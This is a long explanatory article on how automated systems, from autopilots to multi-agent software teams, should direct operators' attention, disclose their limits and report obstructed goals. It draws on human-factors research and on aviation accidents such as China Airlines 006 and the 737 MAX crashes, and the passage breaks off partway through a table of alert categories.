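# Automation as a team player: how automated systems direct attention, signal their limits and report obstructed goals

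## What it means for automation to be a team player

Automation is machinery or software that does work a person would otherwise do, but it seldom does all of that work. A pilot monitors the autopilot, an operator supervises a group of unmanned vehicles, and a planner checks the route that an algorithm proposed. The outcome in each case depends partly on what the person knows about the machine. Researchers in human factors and cognitive engineering, which study how people perceive and decide at work and how equipment can support them, have asked since at least the 1980s what a machine should communicate to the people who depend on it. They call automation a "team player" when it communicates well enough for person and machine to coordinate.

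*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates good design with a hypothetical autonomous ground vehicle whose route crosses a bridge that is no longer there. The vehicle notifies the person it works with that the missing bridge will slow it down and that it will not reach the target on time, so that person can send another vehicle, change the plan or accept the delay. The guide also describes Advanced IMPACT, a real prototype command-and-control system for unmanned vehicles that military research laboratories had built and that experienced operators tried out in July 2017. When a sensor failed on one of its vehicles, the vehicle carried on until the operator noticed the problem and dealt with it.

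The message about the bridge is an alert, a signal that a system sends unasked to direct a person's attention. A false alarm is an alert with no real problem behind it, and a miss is a real problem with no alert, like the failed sensor. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It found that misses by automated safeguards could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and that false alarms could lead crews to take the wrong action.

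### Observability and directability

The suspicion that poor communication does more harm than automation itself predates the phrase "team player". Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the equipment of his day had reached an awkward middle level of intelligence. It was powerful enough to take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality or give its operators the continual feedback that human colleagues routinely give one another. Norman concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more so, and that designers should assume errors will happen and provide continual feedback.

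Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that many joint systems (the people and machines that do a job together) perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. They think the traditional assumption that "human error" is to blame when a joint system performs badly gets the human contribution nearly backwards.

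If that is right, accident records mislead by making an operator's wrong guess about what the machine was doing look like the cause of the accident. Nobody records the ordinary days when operators guessed correctly.

Christoffersen and Woods's remedy is to build observability and directability into the machine from the beginning. Observability is how well people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability is how easily they can redirect it when they see a need to intervene. The thesis concerns complex, changing settings where poor performance could have grave consequences, not all automation.

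Showing what automation will do next takes more than a status light. McDermott and colleagues credit the 2002 paper with a requirement that automation show how its activities may evolve. They illustrate it with Auto-GCAS, a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. Chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the intervention approaches, and the manoeuvre begins when their tips touch. A lamp that read "system active" would be just as accurate, but the pilot could not tell from it whether the aircraft would pull up in one second or in thirty.

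Advanced IMPACT had some directability, but not all that an operator wants. The operator could quickly pause or cancel a "play", a task pattern that the operator or the software calls up for the vehicles to carry out. Moving vehicles from one play to another was harder, and the evaluation listed this among the things to improve. Observability also had gaps, because plays that the software started on its own appeared in the list without explanation, and the operator had to investigate why.

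The two properties also depend on each other. People need to see what the automation is doing to know when to redirect it, and they need a quick way to redirect it to act on what they see. The aviation cases that Woods summarises include failures of both kinds. Some changes in the automation's configuration were invisible to the crew or poorly communicated, and some automated systems counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to recover. The cases also give some support to the claim about resourcefulness, since flight crews played a central part in resolving the automation's misbehaviour, mostly by reconfiguring it. But the evidence is limited to eighteen events, all of them abnormal, and the summary comes from one of the two people who proposed the thesis. The cases make it plausible that uncommunicative machines contribute to accidents, but they don't show how often this happens.

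### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

Observability and directability describe what a person can see and do, but not what the person and the automation have to tell each other, or when. Woods addressed that problem in a 2004 paper with the psychologist Gary Klein and three other researchers, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Klein and colleagues started from teams of people. They define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and they say it requires participants to agree to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground.

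They call the agreement the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, and it commits each party to some alignment of goals, which typically means that somebody relaxes a short-term goal of their own for a longer-term one. The longer-term goal can be shared, as when relay runners want their team to win, or individual, as when drivers on a motorway each want only their own safe journey. The parties have to keep renewing the compact and correct mistaken beliefs about each other when they find them.

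The important clause for communication requires a party that intends to drop out of the activity to signal this to the others. Coordination breaks down when someone leaves without a clear signal. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver who is rushing someone to hospital and may have good reason to break the rules of the road. The driver switches on the emergency blinkers to warn everyone else that the car is less predictable than before.

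Predictability makes planning possible, because people cannot time their own actions around a partner whose next action they cannot predict. Long-standing teams become predictable through experience together, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on written procedures. Directability among people is the ability to assess and modify what others are doing as conditions and priorities change, and it works only if the others respond.

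Common ground is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let the parties understand each other's signals. It erodes easily. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he did an aide's job and telephoned to check. In the longer work behind the paper, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a senior anaesthetist walks into an operating room, glances at the monitors and describes what he thinks has happened to the patient. The resident corrects him in three words, and they can then work out together why the patient's heart has slowed. Three words were enough because the senior doctor had stated his understanding in a form the resident could correct, and software rarely gives its users that chance.

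Klein and colleagues list ten challenges in making a machine a team player, and several concern what the machine should communicate. To meet the terms of a Basic Compact, an agent (their word for software or a robot that acts with some independence) must be able to signal that it cannot fully take part. Teamwork models for software agents already typically had a struggling agent notify every other member of an actual or impending failure. It is harder to work out how an agent would recognise that a teammate is having trouble with a task but has not yet failed at it, and when an agent should reveal that it is approaching the limit of its own ability.

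Another challenge is to make the automation's status and intentions obvious. Airliners' flight management systems, which handle much of a flight's navigation and control, sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues want agents to show their targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions. They know that this contradicts the common advice to developers that good automation is barely noticeable. They reject that advice because they think people need a model of the machine as a participant in the work, and can't form one if the machine is designed to escape notice.

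A system that showed everything would bury faint signals in noise. Members of a good team direct each other's attention to the most important signals and changes, taking into account what the other person is busy with. The usual engineering answer is a threshold alarm, which sounds when a measured quantity crosses a fixed line. Klein and colleagues object that a rigid line ignores context. In practice, the quantity crosses the line too early and the system interrupts too often, or it crosses too late and the system is silent when it matters.

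Coordination also takes time and energy, since the parties must send signals, read them and monitor each other's status, and this effort can easily become excessive. The compact commits the parties both to making the effort and to limiting it. For an agent, that means conforming to the operator's needs instead of making the operator adapt to it. The demands to reveal status and to economise therefore conflict, and the paper gives no formula for balancing them. It argues from cases and from the study of conversation, and reports no measurements. It presents the challenges partly as a blueprint for design and partly as "cautionary tales".

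### From research papers to "shall" statements

Engineers who build large systems work from requirements, which are statements of what the system shall do, but research papers are not written in that form. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the United States government, found that designers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful published guidance on human-machine teaming. McDermott and colleagues wrote their guide to close that gap. They surveyed the literature and sorted it into ten themes: observability, predictability, directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, directability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation and the design process. For every theme except the last, which addresses the designer, they turned the papers' advice into sentences that mostly begin "The automation/autonomy shall". They cited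 a source for nearly every one.

The 2002 paper is cited for the requirements that automation direct attention to relevant changes in the monitored process and that the human be able to point the automation at a subproblem when the situation has features the machine may be unaware of. The ten challenges are cited for the requirements that automation give information about status and intentions and that people and machines be able to negotiate local goals within a global one.

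Three duties of communication run through these themes, and each can fail while a system meets the other two.

One part of being a team player is pointing people to critical cues. These include changes in the process, behaviour that deviates from normal, violated constraints, and failures of the automation itself. An alert must come early enough, and contain enough information, for the operator to intervene effectively, and its emphasis must match its importance. The system must also judge whether the person can be interrupted. In the guide's example, an operator misses a critical step in a life-critical process, and an automated assistant cues them immediately. The assistant also has new sensor information, but it holds this back for two minutes until the process is complete.

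Another duty is to disclose what the system could not process or did not consider. For example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and notifies the pilot that it did not account for wind. The recommendation may still be good, but the pilot knows what it left out. Related requirements are that the system communicate its analytical limits and inform the operator when its abilities do not match the task. These problems can lie entirely within the system, even when nothing unusual is happening outside it, so a system that is excellent at spotting external anomalies could still fail to report its own limits.

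The remaining duty is to report obstacles to goals, as the vehicle at the missing bridge did. McDermott and colleagues require automation to direct attention to departures from goals and to events that may critically affect those goals, and to communicate which goal-related actions it can and cannot accomplish. Advanced IMPACT fell short here, as it did with the failed sensors. An operator could give it soft constraints, preferences the plan should respect if possible, but when it could not meet one, it did not make the reason clear.

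The word "shall" makes the guide's requirements sound firmer than the evidence behind them. McDermott and colleagues call the requirements evidence-based, but each can be only as well supported as the paper it came from, and the ten challenges paper, for example, contains no experiment. The wording is also deliberately general. "Enough time" to intervene has no number attached, so a project team has to supply one after interviewing the people who will use the system. McDermott and colleagues also warn that the requirements may contradict one another, because no single system is meant to satisfy them all. One likely conflict involves the requirement, under the theme of trust, that automation shall minimise false alarms. The easiest way to do that is to send fewer alerts, which makes misses more likely.

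### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers defend the metaphor of automation as a team player. In *Automation Myth #4*, Rieth (2023) describes automation as moving from a tool to a team member, and calls it a myth that automation disenfranchises the operator and makes teaming impossible. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that artificial intelligence will reach its full potential only if it includes "teaming intelligence", the ability to work well with people, and that more intelligent systems need more of this ability.

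Others, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object that "teammate" misdescribes a machine and invites misplaced trust. Unlike a human teammate, software has no stake in the outcome and can't answer for a mistake. A person who thinks of it as a colleague may credit it with loyalty or common sense it doesn't have.

Much of the support for this objection comes from the ten-challenges paper itself. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation of their day or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. At most, they could imagine a machine being a team member in the way a young child or a novice is, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. They also noticed that people often predict a teammate's behavior by asking what they would do in the same position, and that this usually fails with machines. If the word "teammate" leads people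 to predict a machine this way, they could become more confident but less accurate. Machines have changed a great deal since 2004, and the comparison with a child now fits some of them badly. People may be even more likely to predict a machine this way when it converses fluently.

These requirements still hold without the team metaphor. Even if we call the cockpit assistant a calculator and the ground vehicle equipment, the pilot needs to know that the assistant ignored the wind, and the vehicle's operator needs to hear about the bridge. McDermott and colleagues use "teaming" in their title, but they hold that humans are ultimately accountable for how the system performs, that the automation should always stay subordinate to the operator, and that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They give an example that Shneiderman could also accept. If an automatic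 landing system is certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots, a pilot should understand from its design not to rely on it in stronger ones.

This reply works better for some requirements than for others. An engineer doesn't have to decide what a machine is to check whether it points to cues, discloses omissions and reports obstacles. Negotiating goals or accepting the aims of an enterprise is harder to restate for a tool, because both seem to require a party with goals of its own to give up. The choice of word also affects who is blamed after an accident. If a vehicle with a failed sensor drives on and nobody notices, calling it a bad teammate puts part of the blame on the vehicle, while calling it a badly designed tool directs the investigator to the people who decided what it would report.

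## Automation that compensates in silence until it reaches its limit

A vehicle that drives on with a failed sensor merely fails to report the problem, but automation can also make a problem harder to notice by doing its job well. Suppose an autopilot is holding an aircraft level while an engine on the right wing gradually loses thrust, so that the aircraft tends to roll right. The autopilot moves the controls slightly to the left to compensate, then moves them further as the thrust falls. The attitude display looks normal throughout because the autopilot is keeping the aircraft level. But the autopilot can move the controls only within a limited range, which engineers call its authority. Once it reaches the limit, it cannot compensate for any further loss of thrust, and the aircraft starts to roll.

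The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit, minutes after the problem began. Whoever takes the controls must immediately make a large correction that they didn't know the autopilot was making, and work out what is wrong while the aircraft is leaving level flight. Klein and colleagues call the result a "bumpy transfer of control". Woods and other researchers call such equipment strong, silent automation. It has much authority to act on its own but gives people little sign of what it is doing or how much authority it has left.

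### An engine failure at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles. About 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, the automatic throttle reduced power and then restored it, but the outer engine on the right wing did not regain power with the other three. Pilots normally counter a lost engine with the rudder, but this autopilot could not control the rudder, so it held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to the left. The flight recorder data come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

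| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | level | Throttles about to advance |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | Right outer engine stuck at low thrust |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left | Engine had failed completely at about 10:12:42 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | about 3° left | Autopilot at its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level | Slow roll to the right under way |
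| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | Captain trying to stop the loss of airspeed |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | Captain switches the autopilot off |

For almost three minutes, the captain's attitude display showed the wings level or banked slightly left, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees. Falling airspeed was the obvious symptom and absorbed his attention. The wheel's growing deflection was also visible, but the wheel was not part of his regular instrument scan, and his hands were not on it.

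The captain switched off the autopilot to get the nose down faster, but he had not grasped how far the aircraft had rolled. Within about four seconds the wheel was back at the centre, which removed the correction. Soon afterwards the recorder shows several seconds of right wheel, in the same direction as the roll. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The captain regained control when he came out of the clouds and could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail had broken off.

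Other factors also contributed. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the preceding days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude. This time the flight engineer forgot to close a valve that drew air from the engine, and the captain ordered a restart at 41,000 feet, although a restart could not be expected to work above 30,000. The captain also never applied rudder, although his training manual called for it. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, but the NTSB concluded that neither fatigue nor boredom explained his mistakes. It named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing one. The NTSB acknowledged that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but its report made no recommendations of any kind.

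### A fuel leak and a ridge of ice

An automatic system can mask a problem without moving the flight controls. Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330, left Toronto for Lisbon in August 2001 with 306 people aboard. It carried 47.9 tonnes of fuel, which the airline's parent company, Transat, puts at 5.5 tonnes more than the regulations required. According to FAA's *Airbus A330-243*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, fuel began leaking at the right engine 3 hours 46 minutes into the flight, and the crew diverted towards the Azores 1 hour 7 minutes later. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-243 C-GITS, Friday 24 August 2001* records that they had noticed an imbalance between the tanks only at 05:36 UTC, when fuel had been leaking for most of an hour.

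The usual explanation for the delay is that the aircraft automatically moved fuel from a tank in the tail to the wings. This replaced some of the fuel the right wing was losing and postponed the imbalance that would have revealed the leak. The right engine stopped about 150 nautical miles from Lajes air base, the left one stopped later, and the crew glided the aircraft to a landing that everyone survived.

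Portugal's investigators published the official report, GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004). According to FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew*, they found that the aircraft's monitoring display gave no "clear, unambiguous indication or warning that a fuel leak existed". They asked for a warning as soon as the fuel on board no longer matched the fuel used by the engines. This comparison would catch a leak that tank-by-tank readings can hide, because moving fuel between tanks doesn't change the total. The investigators also criticised the crew for sloppy procedures that made the leak harder to discover. The leak began with maintenance. Code7700's *Case Study Air Transat 236* quotes the official finding that a hydraulic line probably lost whatever clearance it had at installation once the system pressurised it.

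Wing icing is often used as an example of silent compensation, but the best-known icing accident fits the pattern only partly. American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, was waiting to land at Chicago on 31 October 1994 when it met freezing drizzle. A ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the leading edge. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) show two small increases in drag, about 24 and 6 minutes before the aircraft went out of control, and the autopilot stayed on through both.

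At 15:57:21, as the aircraft descended, a warning sounded that it was flying too fast for its extended flaps, and the crew retracted them. The autopilot then raised the nose to hold the descent rate the crew had selected, which increased the angle at which the wing met the air. When that angle passed 5 degrees, the airflow behind the ice ridge began to separate from the wing. The air pressure that normally pushes the right aileron (the hinged surface that controls roll) back towards neutral now pushed it further out. At 15:57:33 the ailerons began to move, and about half a second later they were at 13.43 degrees out of a possible 14. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do whenever the ailerons move faster than 3.6 degrees a second, leaving the crew to control an aircraft that was already rolling hard. It hit the ground about 25 seconds later, killing all 68 people on board.

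The transfer was bumpy, and the autopilot had raised the nose without announcing it. But these data do not show aileron effort growing for minutes, as the wheel did in the China Airlines case. One of the pilots mentioned the ice nine minutes before the upset, and the first officer mentioned it again two minutes before, but they could not see its effect on the ailerons. The stall warning did not account for this kind of ice, and the ice detector was unreliable with large drops close to freezing.

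The NTSB blamed the manufacturer, ATR, for not fully disclosing what it knew about freezing precipitation, and also blamed the French and American regulators. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, replied that the crew's failure to leave the icing conditions led directly to the accident. It said the airline and its crews had been warned that ice could make the autopilot disconnect itself and the aircraft roll. Warwick reported in the aviation press that the two agencies disagreed mainly about how explicit those warnings had been. Even if the BEA is right, the crews still had to remember a written warning at a moment when nothing in the cockpit repeated it.

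### The 737 MAX: a disturbance made by the automation

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, also involved strong, silent automation, but here the software created a disturbance instead of offsetting an existing one, as the China Airlines autopilot had. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft whose flight path was otherwise normal.

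*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the first accident, Lion Air Flight 610, from the pilots' side. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, which warns of a stall, and alerts for disagreeing altitude and airspeed readings appeared seconds later. All of these came from the same bad sensor data, but the pilots could not tell from any of them that MCAS was about to move the stabiliser, and this crew did not know that MCAS existed. MCAS became active when they retracted the flaps. Earlier evidence gave pilots reason to expect that pulling back on the column would stop an unwanted nose-down movement, because a switch under the floor cuts off the electric motor. The designers had disabled that switch while MCAS was active, so pulling back would stop an ordinary runaway but not one caused by MCAS, and the pilots had no way to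 tell which they had.

The captain corrected the stabiliser with his thumb switch after each of 21 MCAS activations. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The first officer had earlier had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the crew apparently never completed it. At one point they had also extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, but they later raised them.

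Barshi and colleagues point out that the captain never mentioned what he was doing with the trim, so the first officer may have known nothing about it. In effect, the captain was compensating in silence, as automation can. His corrections kept the aircraft flying normally, and the person who took over from him inherited a task that nobody had described.

### Norman's argument about feedback

The NTSB's account of the China Airlines accident implies that the captain should have used less automation, by switching off the autopilot and feeling the growing pull himself. Norman used the same accident in the 1990 version of his argument for better feedback, and rejected "over-automation" as the explanation.

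Norman's best support for this is a thought experiment. One captain gives control to an autopilot and another gives it to a first officer who flies by hand. Both captains have stopped flying, so if the problem with automation were only that it takes the person out of the task, they should be equally badly off. Norman thought the second captain would be much safer. The autopilot makes its corrections without reporting them, whereas a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably mention it, and the two pilots would start looking for the reason long before the controls reached their limit.

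The China Airlines record supports Norman, up to a point. The wheel angle contained the information the captain needed, and the autopilot's limit was a known number. A designer could have turned these into a message without taking any work away from the autopilot. The Lion Air captain is an awkward case for the thought experiment, however, because he was a person under stress and he did not remark on it. A human at the controls doesn't guarantee the commentary that Norman was counting on, so giving it has to be part of the job, whether a person or a machine is doing that job.

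Feedback is not always enough. The crew of the second MAX to crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, supposedly knew about MCAS and how to disable it. But at the speed they had reached, the air loads on the tail were too great for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and when they switched the electric motor back on, MCAS regained control of the stabiliser. The software's excessive authority was a separate fault in that accident.

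### How long until the limit?

If a controller is to warn people before it runs out of authority, its designers have to decide when. The fixed thresholds that Klein and colleagues criticised give very uneven warning, because they are based on how much effort the controller is using, while the person needs enough time to respond. For example, a controller might have 25 units of authority and an alarm that sounds when it is using 10, leaving 15. If the disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute, the person gets 15 minutes' warning. If it grows by 10 units a minute, they get 90 seconds.

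The time can be worked out directly. If effort keeps growing at its present rate, then after some time it will have increased by rate × time. It reaches the limit when the current effort plus that increase equals the limit, so:

time to limit = (limit − current effort) / rate of growth

An alarm based on this formula sounds when the result falls below a chosen warning time. The warning time should be at least as long as a person needs to understand the situation and act. Giving people enough time is also the central difficulty with takeover requests in cars. With a warning time of two minutes, the two alarms compare as follows.

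| Growth of the disturbance | Warning from an alarm fixed at 10 units | Effort at which the two-minute alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a minute | 15 minutes | 23 units |
| 5 units a minute | 3 minutes | 15 units |
| 10 units a minute | 90 seconds | 5 units |

The two-minute alarm sounds early only when time is short. It also doesn't sound if effort levels off at 12 units, whereas the fixed alarm would interrupt someone for a problem that the controller can compensate for indefinitely.

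The China Airlines figures allow a rough check. If the wheel moved steadily from 7 to 20 degrees between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, it was at about 13.5 degrees halfway through and moving at 0.43 degrees a second. From there, the formula gives 22 seconds to the limit of 22.9 degrees, but the autopilot took about 48 seconds because the wheel then slowed. A fixed alarm at 40 per cent of authority, as in the example, would have sounded at about 10:12:45, nearly a minute before the limit and two minutes before the captain switched the autopilot off. Either alarm would have been far better for this crew than none, and the choice between them would have mattered much less.

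The formula also doesn't show how little margin remains when the controller's output is steady. At 10:12:30 on the same flight, the wheel had settled at 7 degrees, so the time to limit was infinite. It would also be infinite for a controller holding steady at 24 units out of 25, which has almost nothing left for the next gust. A display should therefore show the remaining margin as well as the time.

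The formula overestimates the time left when growth speeds up. Suppose the controller is again at 10 units, with effort growing by 1 unit a minute, but that rate also rises by 1 unit a minute every minute. The formula still gives 15 minutes. The true time T satisfies T + T²/2 = 15, so it is a little over four and a half minutes.

Noise is harder to handle, because the formula divides by a rate, and small errors in measured effort become large errors in that rate. If each reading can be wrong by half a unit and the system compares readings ten seconds apart, the estimated rate can be wrong by 6 units a minute. A true growth of 1 unit a minute could then look like 7, and the system would warn that about two minutes remain when the true figure is fifteen. The growth could also look like a decline, and the system would give no warning. Comparing readings five minutes apart cuts the error to 0.2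 units a minute and keeps the estimate between 12.5 and about 19 minutes. But a disturbance that grows by 10 units a minute uses up all 25 units in two and a half minutes, before the system can complete the first such comparison.

No amount of tuning would have helped the American Eagle crew either. Their ailerons went from first movement to almost full deflection in about half a second, so a useful warning would have had to be based on the ice or the airflow over the wing, and to come while the ailerons were still behaving normally.

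## Detecting that a goal is obstructed

The time-to-limit formula can warn that a controller is running out of authority, but it doesn't account for where the aircraft is going. An autopilot can have plenty of authority left on an aircraft that has too little fuel to reach its destination. To report that a goal is obstructed, a system needs a record of the goal, a way to compare events with it, and a rule for when to tell the others involved.

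### The duty to report a private discovery

Artificial intelligence researchers worked out such a rule around 1990 in joint intentions theory, a logical account of teamwork. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by obeying signs and rules but aren't doing anything together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, asked what holds a convoy together. Suppose driver A leads driver B until B recognises the way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to keep leading, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also fail when both drivers mean well, since B might pull over with car trouble and A might conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

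Their remedy is a stronger commitment, the joint persistent goal. Two agents have a joint persistent goal p when they meet these conditions:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to come true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as at least a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone.

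Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. In software, a "belief" is a stored statement that the program acts on. An agent has p as a weak goal if it is pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it has concluded that p is already true or can never be true and is trying to make that conclusion mutually believed.

The weak goal removes a contradiction from a simpler definition, which required both agents to keep wanting p until they mutually believed it was achieved or impossible. An agent that discovers alone that p is impossible can't rationally keep wanting it, so it would break the commitment before it could tell anyone. Under the final definition, the agent gives up p but must still meet condition 3, which it can now do only by trying to inform its partner. Levesque and colleagues prove this, although their definition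 of a weak goal already includes most of the duty to inform.

The Basic Compact similarly requires a party that drops out to say so. Joint intentions theory also requires agents to report success, so B has to signal when he recognises the way home. Each agent can then keep working without constantly checking on its partner, because the partner is committed to saying when the work has become pointless.

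Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief. An unreliable radio link makes this doubtful, because the sender needs an acknowledgement, the receiver needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows by example that joint behaviour can occur without this kind of belief. It also proposes a variant of the belief that Friedenberg and Halpern consider, in a sense, both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. If they are right, a designer can require less of the radio link than the 1990 theory does, but the agent that finds the obstacle still has to inform its partner.

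### STEAM and the cost of a message

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes software that implements the theory. Tambe built it after a series of failures in a military simulator, where programs played the pilots of a helicopter company. In one run, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. The programmers had written coordination rules only for the situations they foresaw, so each new failure required another rule.

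Tambe's program, STEAM, gives every pilot the same general rules about teamwork. Each pilot keeps a private record of what it has detected and a copy of what the team mutually believes. Each team activity has conditions that would make it achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. When one of these conditions appears in a pilot's private record but not in its copy of the team's beliefs, the pilot has something to report. For example, a pilot that detects enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the flight plan is over. It includes the tanks' position and direction, which the team needs for its next activity, evading the tanks.

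STEAM can also infer some obstructions from the structure of the plan. A designer specifies whether an activity needs every role or only one of several, and whether one role depends on another. If an activity needs a scout and the only scout crashes and can't send a message, the other pilots can still infer that the activity will fail and look for a substitute.

Reporting everything took a lot of communication, and in hostile territory a radio message could be dangerous. Tambe therefore compares the expected costs of speaking and of silence. A message costs Cc. Silence is free if the others already know the fact, but if they don't, the team pays a penalty Cmt for poor coordination. If τ is the probability that they don't know, a pilot should send the message when:

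τ × Cmt > Cc

Pilots flying in good visibility announce enemy tanks even though the other pilots have probably seen them, because the consequences are severe if they haven't. They don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because the others have probably seen that too and little harm follows if they haven't.

A pilot may also be unsure whether an event really obstructs the goal. Tambe adds δ, the probability that it does, and Cn, the nuisance cost of calling off an activity that could have continued. The rule becomes:

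δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

Suppose that a message carries a penalty of 5, poor coordination 100 and a needless cancellation 40. A distant tank has a 30 per cent chance of blocking the route, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the others haven't noticed it. Silence then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, while cancelling the flight plan has one of 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 33. Silence has the lower penalty, but it leaves the team exposed to the tank. STEAM therefore has a weaker message, which reports a threat to the goal without declaring the goal unachievable. Tambe gives this message no nuisance penalty but assumes that it helps the team less than a definite message. If that adds a penalty of 10, the threat message has a total penalty of 15 and is the best choice.

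Treating nuisance alerts as harmless makes more sense when software receives them than when people do, because a person who hears every few minutes that the mission may be in trouble will probably stop listening.

It's debatable whether an agent that stays silent to avoid the overhead of communicating is still doing its duty. Jennings had earlier built a system whose agents announced that they had achieved a joint goal as soon as they believed it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, by Pynadath and Tambe, expresses both policies in one formal model and points out that the theory requires mutual belief without prescribing how to reach it. On that reading, STEAM's silence is legitimate when the other agents already know. But STEAM has to estimate whether they do, using rough values of low, medium and high, and it assumes that teammates in the same place can all sense the same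 things, which is false if a teammate's sensor fails.

### Inferring trouble from what teammates do

Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, describe such a failure in the same simulator. Three helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where two would land while the third scouted ahead. A sensor failed on one of the two due to land, so its pilot never registered the waypoint and kept following the scout. In another run, a pilot missed the scout's radio call to join the attack and stayed behind indefinitely. The duty to report did not help in either case, because the pilot in trouble had not detected a problem.

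Human observers usually noticed such failures quickly, because they could see one helicopter landing and another flying on and knew that the two were supposed to be doing the same thing. Kaminka and Tambe automated this reasoning with plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's plan from its visible behaviour. Their software holds a library of the plans a pilot might follow and marks those that match what each helicopter is doing. If a landed helicopter matches only "wait at the waypoint" and its partner matches only "fly the route", they no longer share a plan, and the software reports a failure.

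Behaviour is often ambiguous, since a helicopter flying forward could be scouting or still on its way. A single monitor that watches the whole team has to consider several interpretations, and Kaminka and Tambe prove that it can be guaranteed to catch every teamwork failure or to raise no false alarms, but not both. They also prove that the team can achieve both if the pilots monitor one another. Each pilot then needs only one interpretation of what its teammates are doing, which may be wrong, and has to watch only certain key teammates. Each pilot also has the advantage of knowing its own plan, so it only has to guess at the others'.

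These guarantees cover disagreement within the team. Kaminka and Tambe explicitly separate detecting such disagreement from checking whether the team is getting closer to its goal. Three vehicles driving in perfect formation towards a missing bridge would pass every test of teamwork even though their route is blocked.

### Comparing reports with a plan

If team members report their positions, software can compare the reports with the plan and select what a person needs to know. Wilkins, Lee and Berry built two such monitors, called Execution Assistants (*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, 2003). One follows army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and the other small teams of robots.

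The plan lists each member's tasks, with start and end times, destinations and some of the intended effects. For a movement task, the army assistant sets up checks on the unit's timing and position. Location reports then arrive several times a second. A filter discards those that are irrelevant or show no significant change, and the assistant runs its checks on the rest. By default, it counts a unit as out of position at 150 metres from where it should be and late at 30 seconds, but a plan can change these limits for particular tasks.

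Even this comparison requires knowing what the task is for. Suppose ten soldiers are due at a hilltop at 07:00. If they are spread along a curving road, the average of their positions may be a place where nobody is standing. One soldier on the hilltop is enough if the squad's job is to watch a valley, but an attack may need all ten. Wilkins and colleagues therefore gave different types of task their own rules. They listed 62 types and implemented 37.

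They sort the alerts that a plan-based monitor might issue into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Violated plan constraint | A team member is late or out of position |
| Violated policy constraint | A robot's battery is running low |
| New opportunity | A target appears that the plan did not anticipate |
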